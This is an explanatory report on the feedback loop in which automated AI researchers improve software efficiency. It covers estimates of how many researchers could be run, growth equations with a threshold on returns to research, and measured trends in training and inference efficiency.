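# The feedback loop between AI efficiency gains and the number of automated AI researchers

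## What is the loop, and how many automated researchers could it start with?

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, which consists of designing, training and testing AI systems. They mostly write code and run experiments. If they come to do all of the work, a feedback loop becomes possible. Better software lets a company run more automated researchers on the computers it already owns, and those researchers can look for ways to improve the software further. Depending on conditions, the loop could make AI progress accelerate on a fixed stock of hardware, which is known as a software intelligence explosion, or it could fade, so that progress continues but its growth rate keeps falling.

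### Once round the loop

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and an AI system that can do every task its human researchers do. The company runs many copies of the system. Some propose changes to the software, while others write code, run tests and compare results. Eventually they find a change that lets the system do the same work with half the computation. Once the company installs it, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which then start looking for the next improvement.

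Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate one turn of the loop with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One copy of the AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two copies, which together write two papers a month. The second doubling is then faster than the first if it takes fewer than four papers, and slower if it takes more. More generally, the returns to research effort, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Successive doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

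| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing hardware and the calculations it performs, whether to train AI systems, to run them or to conduct experiments | The chips in a data centre that work out a chatbot's reply |
| Copy | One running instance of an AI system | Two people ask the same chatbot for help at the same moment, and two copies answer |
| Inference efficiency | How much work of a given quality a system does per unit of compute when it runs ("inference" is the field's word for running a trained system) | A new version translates a letter as well as the old one did, with half the computation |
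| Training efficiency | How little compute it takes to train a system to a given level of performance | A developer matches last year's translation system with a training run half the size |
| Capability | Which tasks a system can do at all, as distinct from how cheaply it does them | A chatbot that could only correct grammar can now draft a contract |
| Full automation | The point at which AI systems can do every task in AI research that people do | Every researcher at the company takes a month off, and the research carries on |

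The loop is simplest when every gain is in inference efficiency, because the number of copies then rises in exact proportion. In practice, software progress mixes gains in efficiency and capability. Forethought gives OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as an example of a release driven mainly by efficiency, since it did similar work to GPT-3.5 faster and more cheaply. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 mostly improved capability. When training becomes more efficient, a developer can build the same system with less compute or a better system with the same compute, and developers have tended to be more excited by the second option.

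In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) account for better researchers by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could well be too cautious, since a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He says a model that tracks only efficiency describes a "labour explosion" and gives something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

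### Counting the researchers

The number of copies a developer can run follows from three quantities:

copies = compute available × efficiency ÷ compute needed per copy

Efficiency starts at 1, and the last term is the compute that one copy needs at that efficiency. If efficiency doubles and the hardware stays the same, the number of copies doubles. Ord writes the same relation as L = CA, where L is AI labour, C is compute and A is efficiency.

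The starting number of automated researchers is likely to be large because training a frontier system takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Once training is finished, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier system at the time could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. It expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

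Chan and colleagues estimate the number more directly by counting tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, each a little shorter than a word on average. They estimate that OpenAI alone could generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day with the compute it has for running models. They take a researcher's daily output to be 5 × 10^5 tokens, the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives about 20 million automated researchers. A day's work could take ten times fewer or ten times more tokens, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers.

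The 20 million are researcher-equivalents, and the number of running copies would be smaller. A copy running nonstop at ten words a second produces a little over a million tokens a day, or roughly two researcher-days by this measure. About nine million copies would then do the work of 20 million researchers.

The method for reaching a figure like 10^13 comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2025. Epoch estimated that OpenAI ran its models on hardware equivalent to 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which is enough for around 10^25 calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needed between 100 billion and 600 billion calculations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch reached a similar figure, 20 trillion, by multiplying about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by some four thousand tokens each and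 adding an allowance for business customers.

The supply of tokens is less uncertain than the number of tokens that equals a day of human work, and Epoch's estimates based on different conversions vary widely. If a token of model output is worth a token of human thought, and people think at about 380 words a minute, a working day is about 240,000 tokens and OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. Basing the conversion on the tokens GPT-5 used for software tasks that take a person an hour lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch settled on a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides the available compute by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000 on the same hardware.

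The token supply has also grown since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's computing power rose around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the past year. Updating the estimate would therefore probably raise the number of automated researchers several-fold, which is still within the tenfold margin that Chan and colleagues allow.

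All of these totals depend on Chan and colleagues' stated assumption that a system with the research ability of a top human expert will cost about as much to run as today's systems do. The benchmark figure measures how much text models produced while attempting a day's work, but it doesn't establish that the text was worth a day of an expert's work. If the first system to reach that standard has to write far more, or if each token costs far more to produce, the workforce shrinks in proportion.

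### If the first system is expensive to run

There is good reason to expect that it will be. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, and developers can improve its results by giving it more compute for each task. The first system to match experts in every area may rely heavily on this method. Forethought considers a system that has to think for thousands of seconds to produce as much useful work as an expert produces in one second. Ten million copies of it would do the work of only a few thousand people.

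Applying the same adjustment to the estimate by Chan and colleagues gives 20,000 automated researchers. A system 1,000 times more expensive to run needs the equivalent of 5 × 10^8 tokens for a researcher-day, and the adjusted estimate is 10^13 tokens divided by that number.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs like today's | 2 million | 20 million | 200 million |
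| 1,000 times dearer | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 times dearer, with a tenth of the hardware for running models | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The last row accounts for research copies having to share hardware with other uses. The 10^13 tokens are everything OpenAI could generate in a day, including answers to paying customers. Epoch AI estimated that running models took about 44% of the company's compute, with the rest going to training and experiments. A company could take chips from running models, which would lose it revenue, or from training and experiments, which would slow the experiments that automated researchers need to test their ideas. If it gave research a tenth of the hardware that runs its models, it would start with about 2,000 automated researchers. Epoch counted roughly 10,000 employees at all the frontier companies together, not all of them researchers. On these numbers,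 the initial effect of full automation would be similar to that of a round of hiring.

That might soon change. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a measurement showing that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that pace, a thousandfold premium would disappear in under three years. Part of the fall comes from cheaper and better hardware, so on fixed chips it would take longer unless the new researchers sped up progress. Forethought accordingly expects AI to contribute orders of magnitude more research labour than people do soon after full automation, even if the first system is expensive. The starting headcount therefore affects how abruptly the change arrives, but whether progress then speeds up or fades depends on r.

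### From faster chips to better software

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and the first of its kind would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The argument depends on how good the designer is, not on how many designers there are.

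Solomonoff (1985) introduced numbers in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, observing that training the first human-level machine would be very expensive but training the next would cost little, because one machine can copy its memory to another. The scientists and engineers responsible for progress in computing numbered several thousand at most, so ten thousand duplicates would match them. The price of computing was then halving every four years or so, and Solomonoff reasoned that doubling the workforce would make it halve every two. The lower price would make it possible to run more artificial scientists, which would make prices fall even faster.

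Two equations describe the process. Let c be the size of the research community, people and machines together, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machines:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The constant A makes x double every four years when c stays at its starting value of 1. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a definite date. In Solomonoff's main example, ten thousand machines initially cost $100 million, the world spends $10 million a year on them, and c reaches infinity after about 11 years. Solomonoff took this to mean that the equations would break down before then, and he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold.

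A simpler version of the example is better known. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by researchers who are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years. Ord credits this version to Solomonoff, whose article includes only the fall from four years to two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, posted the argument to a mailing list in 1996 and gave the shrinking intervals in an essay that year. The essay survives in a quotation in *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers. He distinguishes this "speed explosion" from Good's intelligence explosion and notes that Solomonoff also described a "population explosion" of AI researchers. The simplest form of the loop,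 in which efficiency gains are used to run more copies, is a population explosion.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much the result depends on the assumptions. In his first model, each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed goes to infinity at a fixed date. Moravec thought it too optimistic to assume that knowledge multiplies speed, so he weakened that assumption. If computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. If the number of computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total power rises with the square of knowledge and again goes to infinity at a fixed date. Along with advances in circuits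 and chip design, Moravec's examples of useful knowledge already included a better sorting algorithm, which gives the same result with half the computation.

These models still relied mainly on hardware, which is slow to change. A new chip design has to be manufactured and data centres take years to build, whereas a developer can use improved software almost at once. By 2010 attention had begun to shift to software. Chalmers judged it to be the biggest obstacle to human-level AI. Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman gave a talk that year on a "software-limited" singularity, and in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) Sandberg summarised its conclusion that an early singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. The headcount formula suggests one reason, since software that arrives later has more hardware to run on.

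In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson went further by holding hardware constant from the moment of full automation and asking what software could do alone. They also dropped Solomonoff's assumption that a research community of constant size doubles computing power every four years indefinitely. As Ord points out, keeping up that pace has in practice required more and more labour. Eth and Davidson instead treated each improvement as harder to find than the last, so the growing number of copies has to offset the rising difficulty.

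## When does the loop speed up, and when does it fade?

Economists wrote an equation for whether growing research effort outpaces rising difficulty long before anyone applied it to AI. It helps explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant through the 20th century while the number of researchers multiplied.

### The Jones equation

Around 1990, the leading theories of growth tied the growth rate of technology to the number of researchers. Twice as many researchers would make technology grow twice as fast, year after year, and a steadily expanding workforce would make growth itself accelerate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified version of the theory. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, with δ as the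 constant, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

For AI, A is software efficiency, which starts at 1, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour at a given moment, and δ (delta) is a constant set so that the equation matches the pace seen in practice.

λ (lambda) measures how much faster discovery goes when more researchers work at once. One percent more researchers raise the pace by λ percent, so doubling their number multiplies it by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice the staff makes twice the progress. If λ is 0.7, twice the staff makes only about 1.6 times the progress. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, suggests a value below 1, because researchers working at the same time may duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The value in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is 0.75, after work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues,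 and Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, take 0.6 as their middle value.

β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of improvement into a growth rate:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If the staff stays the same, each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 2^β. Suppose β is 1 and a team raises efficiency from 1 to 2 in its first year. It then reaches 3 in the second year and 4 in the third, so the amount it adds each year stays the same while the percentage gain shrinks. If β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help enough for the yearly amount to grow, though the percentage still falls. If β is above 1, even the yearly amount shrinks. Jones compares that case to a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes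 the next one harder. Setting β to 0 and λ to 1 gives the older theories and Solomonoff's assumption that a constant workforce produces steady doublings.

The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. In ordinary research, the workforce grows for outside reasons, such as a rising population or bigger budgets. If it doubles at regular intervals, efficiency eventually doubles r times per interval. For example, if r is 1.4 and the workforce doubles every two years, efficiency doubles 1.4 times every two years. The total effort spent to date also doubles every two years, which is why λ/β matches the definition of r based on cumulative effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the same relation to measure the return to research, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort.

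### Letting the copies do the research

After full automation, the workforce on a fixed stock of chips grows only when efficiency does:

L = kA

Here k is the number of copies that the chips can run at the start. Putting kA in place of L gives:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = δ · (kA)^λ · A^(−β) = c · A^(λ−β)

The constant c combines δ with k^λ, so only the last term changes over time. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1. Epoch AI and Chan and colleagues both derive the threshold this way.

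Solving the equation gives the whole path. If g is the growth rate at the start and r is anything except 1, efficiency at time t is:

A = [1 − (λ−β) · g · t]^(−1/(λ−β))

When r is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at a definite date, and efficiency goes to infinity as that date approaches. When r is below 1, λ−β is negative, so the bracket grows and efficiency rises as a power of time. The growth rate falls towards zero but never reaches it, so in this equation efficiency keeps rising without limit even as the loop fades. When r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate.

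Cunningham and colleagues call these outcomes self-sustaining acceleration, fizzling out and a knife-edge. Forethought suggests that people could hold progress close to the knife-edge value of 1, even though a value of exactly 1 seems like a curiosity. They might put up barriers when AI seemed to be moving too fast and remove them when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the Covid pandemic.

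An infinite result means the equation has been applied outside the range where it holds. Chan and colleagues note that computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1, and that economists have checked models of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define self-sustaining acceleration as a condition at one moment, which can hold for a while and then lapse. Even temporary acceleration would be notable. The equation also treats improvement as continuous, a simplification that Ord criticises.

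### How long each doubling takes

Under the same equation, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for the recent pace of software progress in training.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.23 times as long | 4.5, 5.5, 6.8, 8.4, 10.3 |
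| 1 | 1 | 1 | Equal | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.76 times as long | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 0.87 times as long | 4.5, 3.9, 3.4, 3.0, 2.6 |

With λ at 0.7 and β at 1, the loop fades. After three years, efficiency is growing at about a third of its initial rate. It has still risen about 33-fold, compared with 256-fold if the original pace had continued.

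The values 1.40 and 1.01 come from Chan and colleagues, who averaged central estimates for three areas of AI research. The growth rate rises by about 31% with every doubling, so it increases tenfold after about eight and a half doublings. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and together they take roughly 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In this model, growth becomes infinite only two months later, at around 19 months, because the pace is inversely proportional to the time left before that date.

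The weak point in this calculation is λ. A value of 1.40 implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, so each researcher becomes more productive as their number grows. Specialisation could conceivably have that effect, but the usual reason for including λ is that people working in parallel get in each other's way. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort among the forces that would slow the loop, which is hard to reconcile with a λ above 1.

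Estimates of the ratio r = λ/β are also more trustworthy than separate estimates of λ and β. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, but a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5 fits those two rates just as well as a λ of 1.4 with a β of 1. Estimating λ and β separately requires either data on how progress responded when the number of researchers changed abruptly or an assumption made in advance.

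The last row of the table keeps r the same and lowers λ to 0.7. The threshold doesn't change and the loop still accelerates, but the tenfold rise in pace now takes about 32 months and 17 doublings of efficiency. That is a gain of around 130,000-fold, compared with under 400-fold for Chan and colleagues' values. The exponent λ−β equals λ × (1 − 1/r), so r alone determines whether the loop accelerates, but λ also affects how quickly. A forecast of how fast a software intelligence explosion would go therefore needs a good estimate of λ as well as r.

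### The jump at the start

Full automation can also speed progress up once, because many copies start work together. Whether progress then keeps accelerating is a separate question, which Eth and Davidson's toy model illustrates. The model starts with one copy, and each copy writes one paper a month. In Forethought's fading example, each doubling of the number of copies takes three times as many papers as the last: 2, then 6, then 18. There are only twice as many copies to write them each time, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In the accelerating example, each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last: 2, then 3, then 4.5. These doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

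Suppose the fading example starts with ten copies instead of one. Every doubling now takes a tenth as long, so the first three take 0.2, 0.3 and 0.45 months. The loop still fades, because each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. But it completes its seventh doubling, a 128-fold gain, after 6.4 months, while the accelerating example with a single copy needs 6.9 months. The accelerating loop overtakes it only during the eighth doubling. A large enough jump at the start can therefore keep a fading loop ahead of an accelerating one for quite some time.

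Forethought roughly guesses that the initial jump would cut the doubling time of AI software from around six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. That is a 32-fold gain in about 300 days, which Forethought very roughly compares with a year of today's progress from software and hardware together. This calculation sets λ to 1, which means it ignores duplicated effort. With λ at 0.7 and the same r, progress slows more gradually, and the gain over those 300 days is about 54-fold. A lower λ makes progress speed up or slow down more gradually, but it also makes the initial jump smaller.

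In the equation, multiplying the workforce by n multiplies the pace of progress by n^λ. If λ is 0.7, going from 2,000 human researchers to the equivalent of 20 million, a ten-thousandfold increase, would make progress about 630 times faster. That figure is hard to take seriously, because nobody has tested the equation anywhere near that range. Researchers also need hardware to run experiments, and adding AI copies doesn't add hardware.

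Davidson and Houlden get a much lower number. They suppose that AI replaces every researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much research labour. Their formula accounts for a fixed supply of hardware for experiments, and with their middle assumptions it gives a 15-fold speed-up. The extra copies contribute a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking a factor of 5.5. Faster thinking contributes more because they apply the penalty for duplicated effort only to extra copies working in parallel. After considering surveys of AI researchers and the possibility that earlier systems will already have made the easy gains, they settle on a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

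A jump of this kind shortens everything that comes after it. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the initial speed halves the time the whole process takes. Chan and colleagues calculate their 17 months from today's pace, with no jump. If full automation first made progress eight times faster, the further tenfold increase would take about two months, or four months with λ at 0.7. The timing therefore depends as much on the assumed size of the jump as on the choice of λ, and estimates of the jump rest largely on judgement.

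### What expensive copies change

The compute needed to run a copy enters the equation only through k. If the first fully capable system needs 1,000 times more compute to run, the same chips can run only a thousandth as many copies, and with λ at 0.7 progress starts out 126 times slower. A first doubling that would have taken one month takes ten and a half years. But λ−β is unchanged, so each doubling is still shorter than the last by the same proportion, and the threshold is still an r of 1. The model already counts later software improvements that reduce the compute per copy as increases in A. Epoch AI makes the general point that the constant in front of the equation affects the speed of progress but not the kind of path it follows.

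Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion from a different model, which uses a reproduction number, as in epidemiology. The number compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next improvement. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. Under full automation, the first quantity is λ in the Jones equation and the second is β, so the reproduction number is r. In Burtsev's basic model, more money, hardware or staff can speed up progress without changing the number.

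Whether the loop speeds up or fades therefore depends on whether r stays above 1, not on how much the copies cost. In practice, the time the copies take to double their efficiency could matter more than whether r is above 1, because no company would wait ten years for that doubling when it could keep its human researchers at work.

### When people are still on the staff

Suppose, then, that a company keeps a fixed human staff and adds as many copies as its chips can run. Suppose also that AI labour is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that the two simply add up. If H is the human staff, total research labour is:

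L = H + kA

Doubling efficiency now doubles only the AI part of the workforce. If AI supplies a share s of all research effort, one percent more efficiency raises total labour by s percent and the pace of discovery by λs percent. The growing difficulty still takes away β percent. Progress accelerates only if λs is greater than β, or:

s > 1/r

This rule is an inference from the Jones equation, and nobody has tested it on a real company. It agrees with a more general condition from Cunningham and colleagues, who multiply the return to research by the percentage rise in research effort from one percent more AI capability, and by the percentage rise in capability from one percent more efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. When AI and human labour add up, and capability rises in proportion to efficiency, the product is r × s.

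| r | AI's share of research effort must exceed | AI labour for each unit of human labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 10 |
| 1.2 | 83% | 5 |
| 1.4 | 71% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |

If r is 1.4, AI has to supply more than about 71% of research effort before the loop accelerates on its own. If r is 1 or less, no share is enough. When r is only slightly above 1, the required share is high, and a small error in r makes a large difference to when acceleration would begin. Effort here is measured by its effect on research, so a system that writes nine-tenths of a company's code may supply far less than nine-tenths of its research effort.

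The condition above assumes perfect substitution, meaning that a company can move work freely between its staff and its AI copies. This is a generous assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the sum of human and AI labour as an upper bound on research capacity, which falls below that bound when some tasks still need people.

Even under that assumption, progress slows before it accelerates. While AI's share of research effort is small, each improvement makes the next one harder to find and adds few researchers to look for it. For example, if AI supplies a tenth of a company's research effort, with r at 1.4 and λ at 0.7, the growth rate first falls to about 47% of its starting value. It starts climbing when AI's share reaches 71%, after efficiency has doubled four and a half times.

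A company that keeps hiring and buying chips might never see this dip. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates suggesting that total staff at frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. New staff and hardware could produce steady or even rapid progress at such a company while the loop itself is still too weak to sustain any acceleration. Conversely, Burtsev finds that a process that has only just passed the threshold may amplify itself so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress.

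## How fast is AI becoming cheaper to train and run at the same performance?

The calculations so far used Chan and colleagues' figure for the growth equation's starting speed, a doubling of software efficiency every 4.5 months. That figure describes the cost of training a system, but the number of copies depends on the cost of running one. Researchers have estimated efficiency gains for both, with doubling times ranging from a few months to eight years.

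### Two kinds of efficiency

Researchers measure efficiency by picking a level of performance, such as a test score, and tracking how much compute it takes to reach that level over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines algorithmic efficiency this way for both training and running AI. In an early example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, with 44 times less training compute. Training efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 months.

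Gains in inference efficiency directly increase the number of copies a company can run, while gains in training efficiency do so indirectly. The company could train the same system with less compute and use the spare chips to run more copies. But if running models takes about 44% of its compute, as in the estimate for OpenAI given earlier, then even if training and experiments needed no compute, it could run only 2.3 times as many copies. The company could also train a smaller system to the same standard, which would take less compute to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that the size of a model, and with it the compute for each token, rises with the square root of training compute. By that rule, a sixfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute for each token by a factor of only 2.4.

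If the developer builds a better system instead, as developers usually do, the gain in copies depends on how many ordinary researchers the better system is worth. Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of r for AI research all use training efficiency, and that nobody knows whether research effort improves inference efficiency at a similar rate.

### The price of running a system

Developers seldom publish how much compute their systems use for each answer, so researchers use prices as a substitute. Gundlach and colleagues collected archived records of the lowest price any provider charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark, since a newer model may cost less per token but write many more of them. They then fitted an equation relating price to score and date to estimate how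 fast the price of a fixed score falls.

The main results exclude any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year. Part of that could reflect shrinking profit margins, so Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation for open-weight models. Any company can download and host these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. Their price for a given score fell 4.6-fold a year, or 3.22-fold after correcting for cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. The correction assumes that hardware costs drop by 30% a year. If performance per dollar rises by 30% a year instead, as in the title of the cited hardware data, the result is about 3.5-fold.

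Only 35 price points support this estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues include all 72 price points for open-weight models, the annual factor drops to 0.85, which would mean that the same performance became slightly more expensive. They prefer the smaller sample because a buyer who cares about cost picks the cheapest model that can do the job, and developers of the other models may have been aiming for speed or different skills. The same reasoning applies to a company running as many automated researchers as its chips allow. A similar result on a benchmark of competition mathematics, 3.28-fold a year, also supports the estimate.

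The price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell fastest for the highest scores. Before any correction, it fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the bottom band. A new AI ability may therefore get cheaper quickly, which would help if the first fully capable research system is expensive to run. Meanwhile, the cost of using the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers were getting better results from larger models and longer reasoning.

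Some of the savings may have required extra training compute. A developer can make a model that is cheaper to run by training a small one for longer than usual, or by training it on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a tenfold cut in running costs takes ten to a hundred times more training compute. Correcting for hardware prices doesn't remove this effect, and with a fixed stock of chips, the extra training would leave less compute for everything else.

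Chan and colleagues cite much steeper price declines, between 9- and 900-fold a year, from an analysis by Ben Cottier and colleagues (2025). An automated workforce would grow a hundredfold in about eight months at 900-fold a year, compared with almost four years at 3.22-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower results to counting tokens, starting a year or more later, and including nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. The steeper figures also include the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so 3.22-fold is the better guide to software gains on fixed chips.

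### The compute needed for training

The 4.5-month figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Many benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

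C = k · ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability improves with more compute, and b measures software quality. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need e^(Δb/k) times less compute to reach the same capability.

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same methods and data. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year, which means training efficiency doubled about every 4.6 months. Chan and colleagues round this to 4.5.

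The estimates are very uncertain, mostly because of k. The original Llama models imply a fivefold fall each year, Llama 2 a fourfold fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold fall. Together, the intervals run from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They did exclude distilled models, because a small model's training total leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from.

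Earlier researchers estimated slower progress. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, halved every 9 months (95% interval 4 to 25 months). For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), using 231 models from 2012 to 2023.

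Anson Ho, who worked on both language-model studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026 and doesn't put much trust in any single estimate. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. A simpler method compares the training compute of models with similar ability, but it can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, a pace that would improve efficiency 240-million-fold in a year.

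Ho still thinks that efficiency improves several-fold a year, because different methods and some individual comparisons support that estimate. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a broad multiple-choice test, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

### Gains that depend on scale

These estimates mostly assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that halves the compute needed at around 10^15 calculations but cuts it a thousandfold at around 10^25. If developers adopted it and then trained with more compute each year, they would save a growing proportion. Their efficiency would seem to rise steadily even if nobody made any further discoveries.

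Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect by training older and newer model designs. They compared a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without four later refinements (such as a better way of tracking word order), and an LSTM, a common design for language models before the transformer replaced it from 2017 onwards. They trained each design at several sizes, none above 29 million parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and measured how its prediction errors shrank as compute grew.

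The two transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the later refinements saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale. The LSTM fell further behind as the runs got larger. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the scale of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, where replacing LSTMs with early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. Another 3.7-fold gain comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which also matters more in larger runs.

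The ICML 2026 abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total efficiency gain of 6,930-fold. A later revision lowers the total for 2012 to 2023 to 3,360-fold, including a factor of 1,309 that depends on scale. Under either total, improvements that work equally well at any scale contribute only about 2.6-fold over the whole period, or one doubling every eight years. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown suggested that a doubling every five years would be a clear sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

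The evidence for the large total is thin. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 calculations, so the curves have to be extrapolated across another five orders of magnitude to reach the compute used in 2023. A small error in their slopes would change the total considerably. But when Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference in slope by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain, measured in doublings. The 2.6-fold remainder leaves out improvements in training data and in how text is split into tokens, because the available estimates were too uncertain.

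A company with fixed hardware could no longer get more out of known algorithms each year by training larger models. Gundlach and colleagues use a hypothetical series of ever-larger models to show how much of the measured progress this could remove. The models all use the same refinement, which activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers of the same size. If the models stopped getting larger, the growth relative to LSTMs would stop too.

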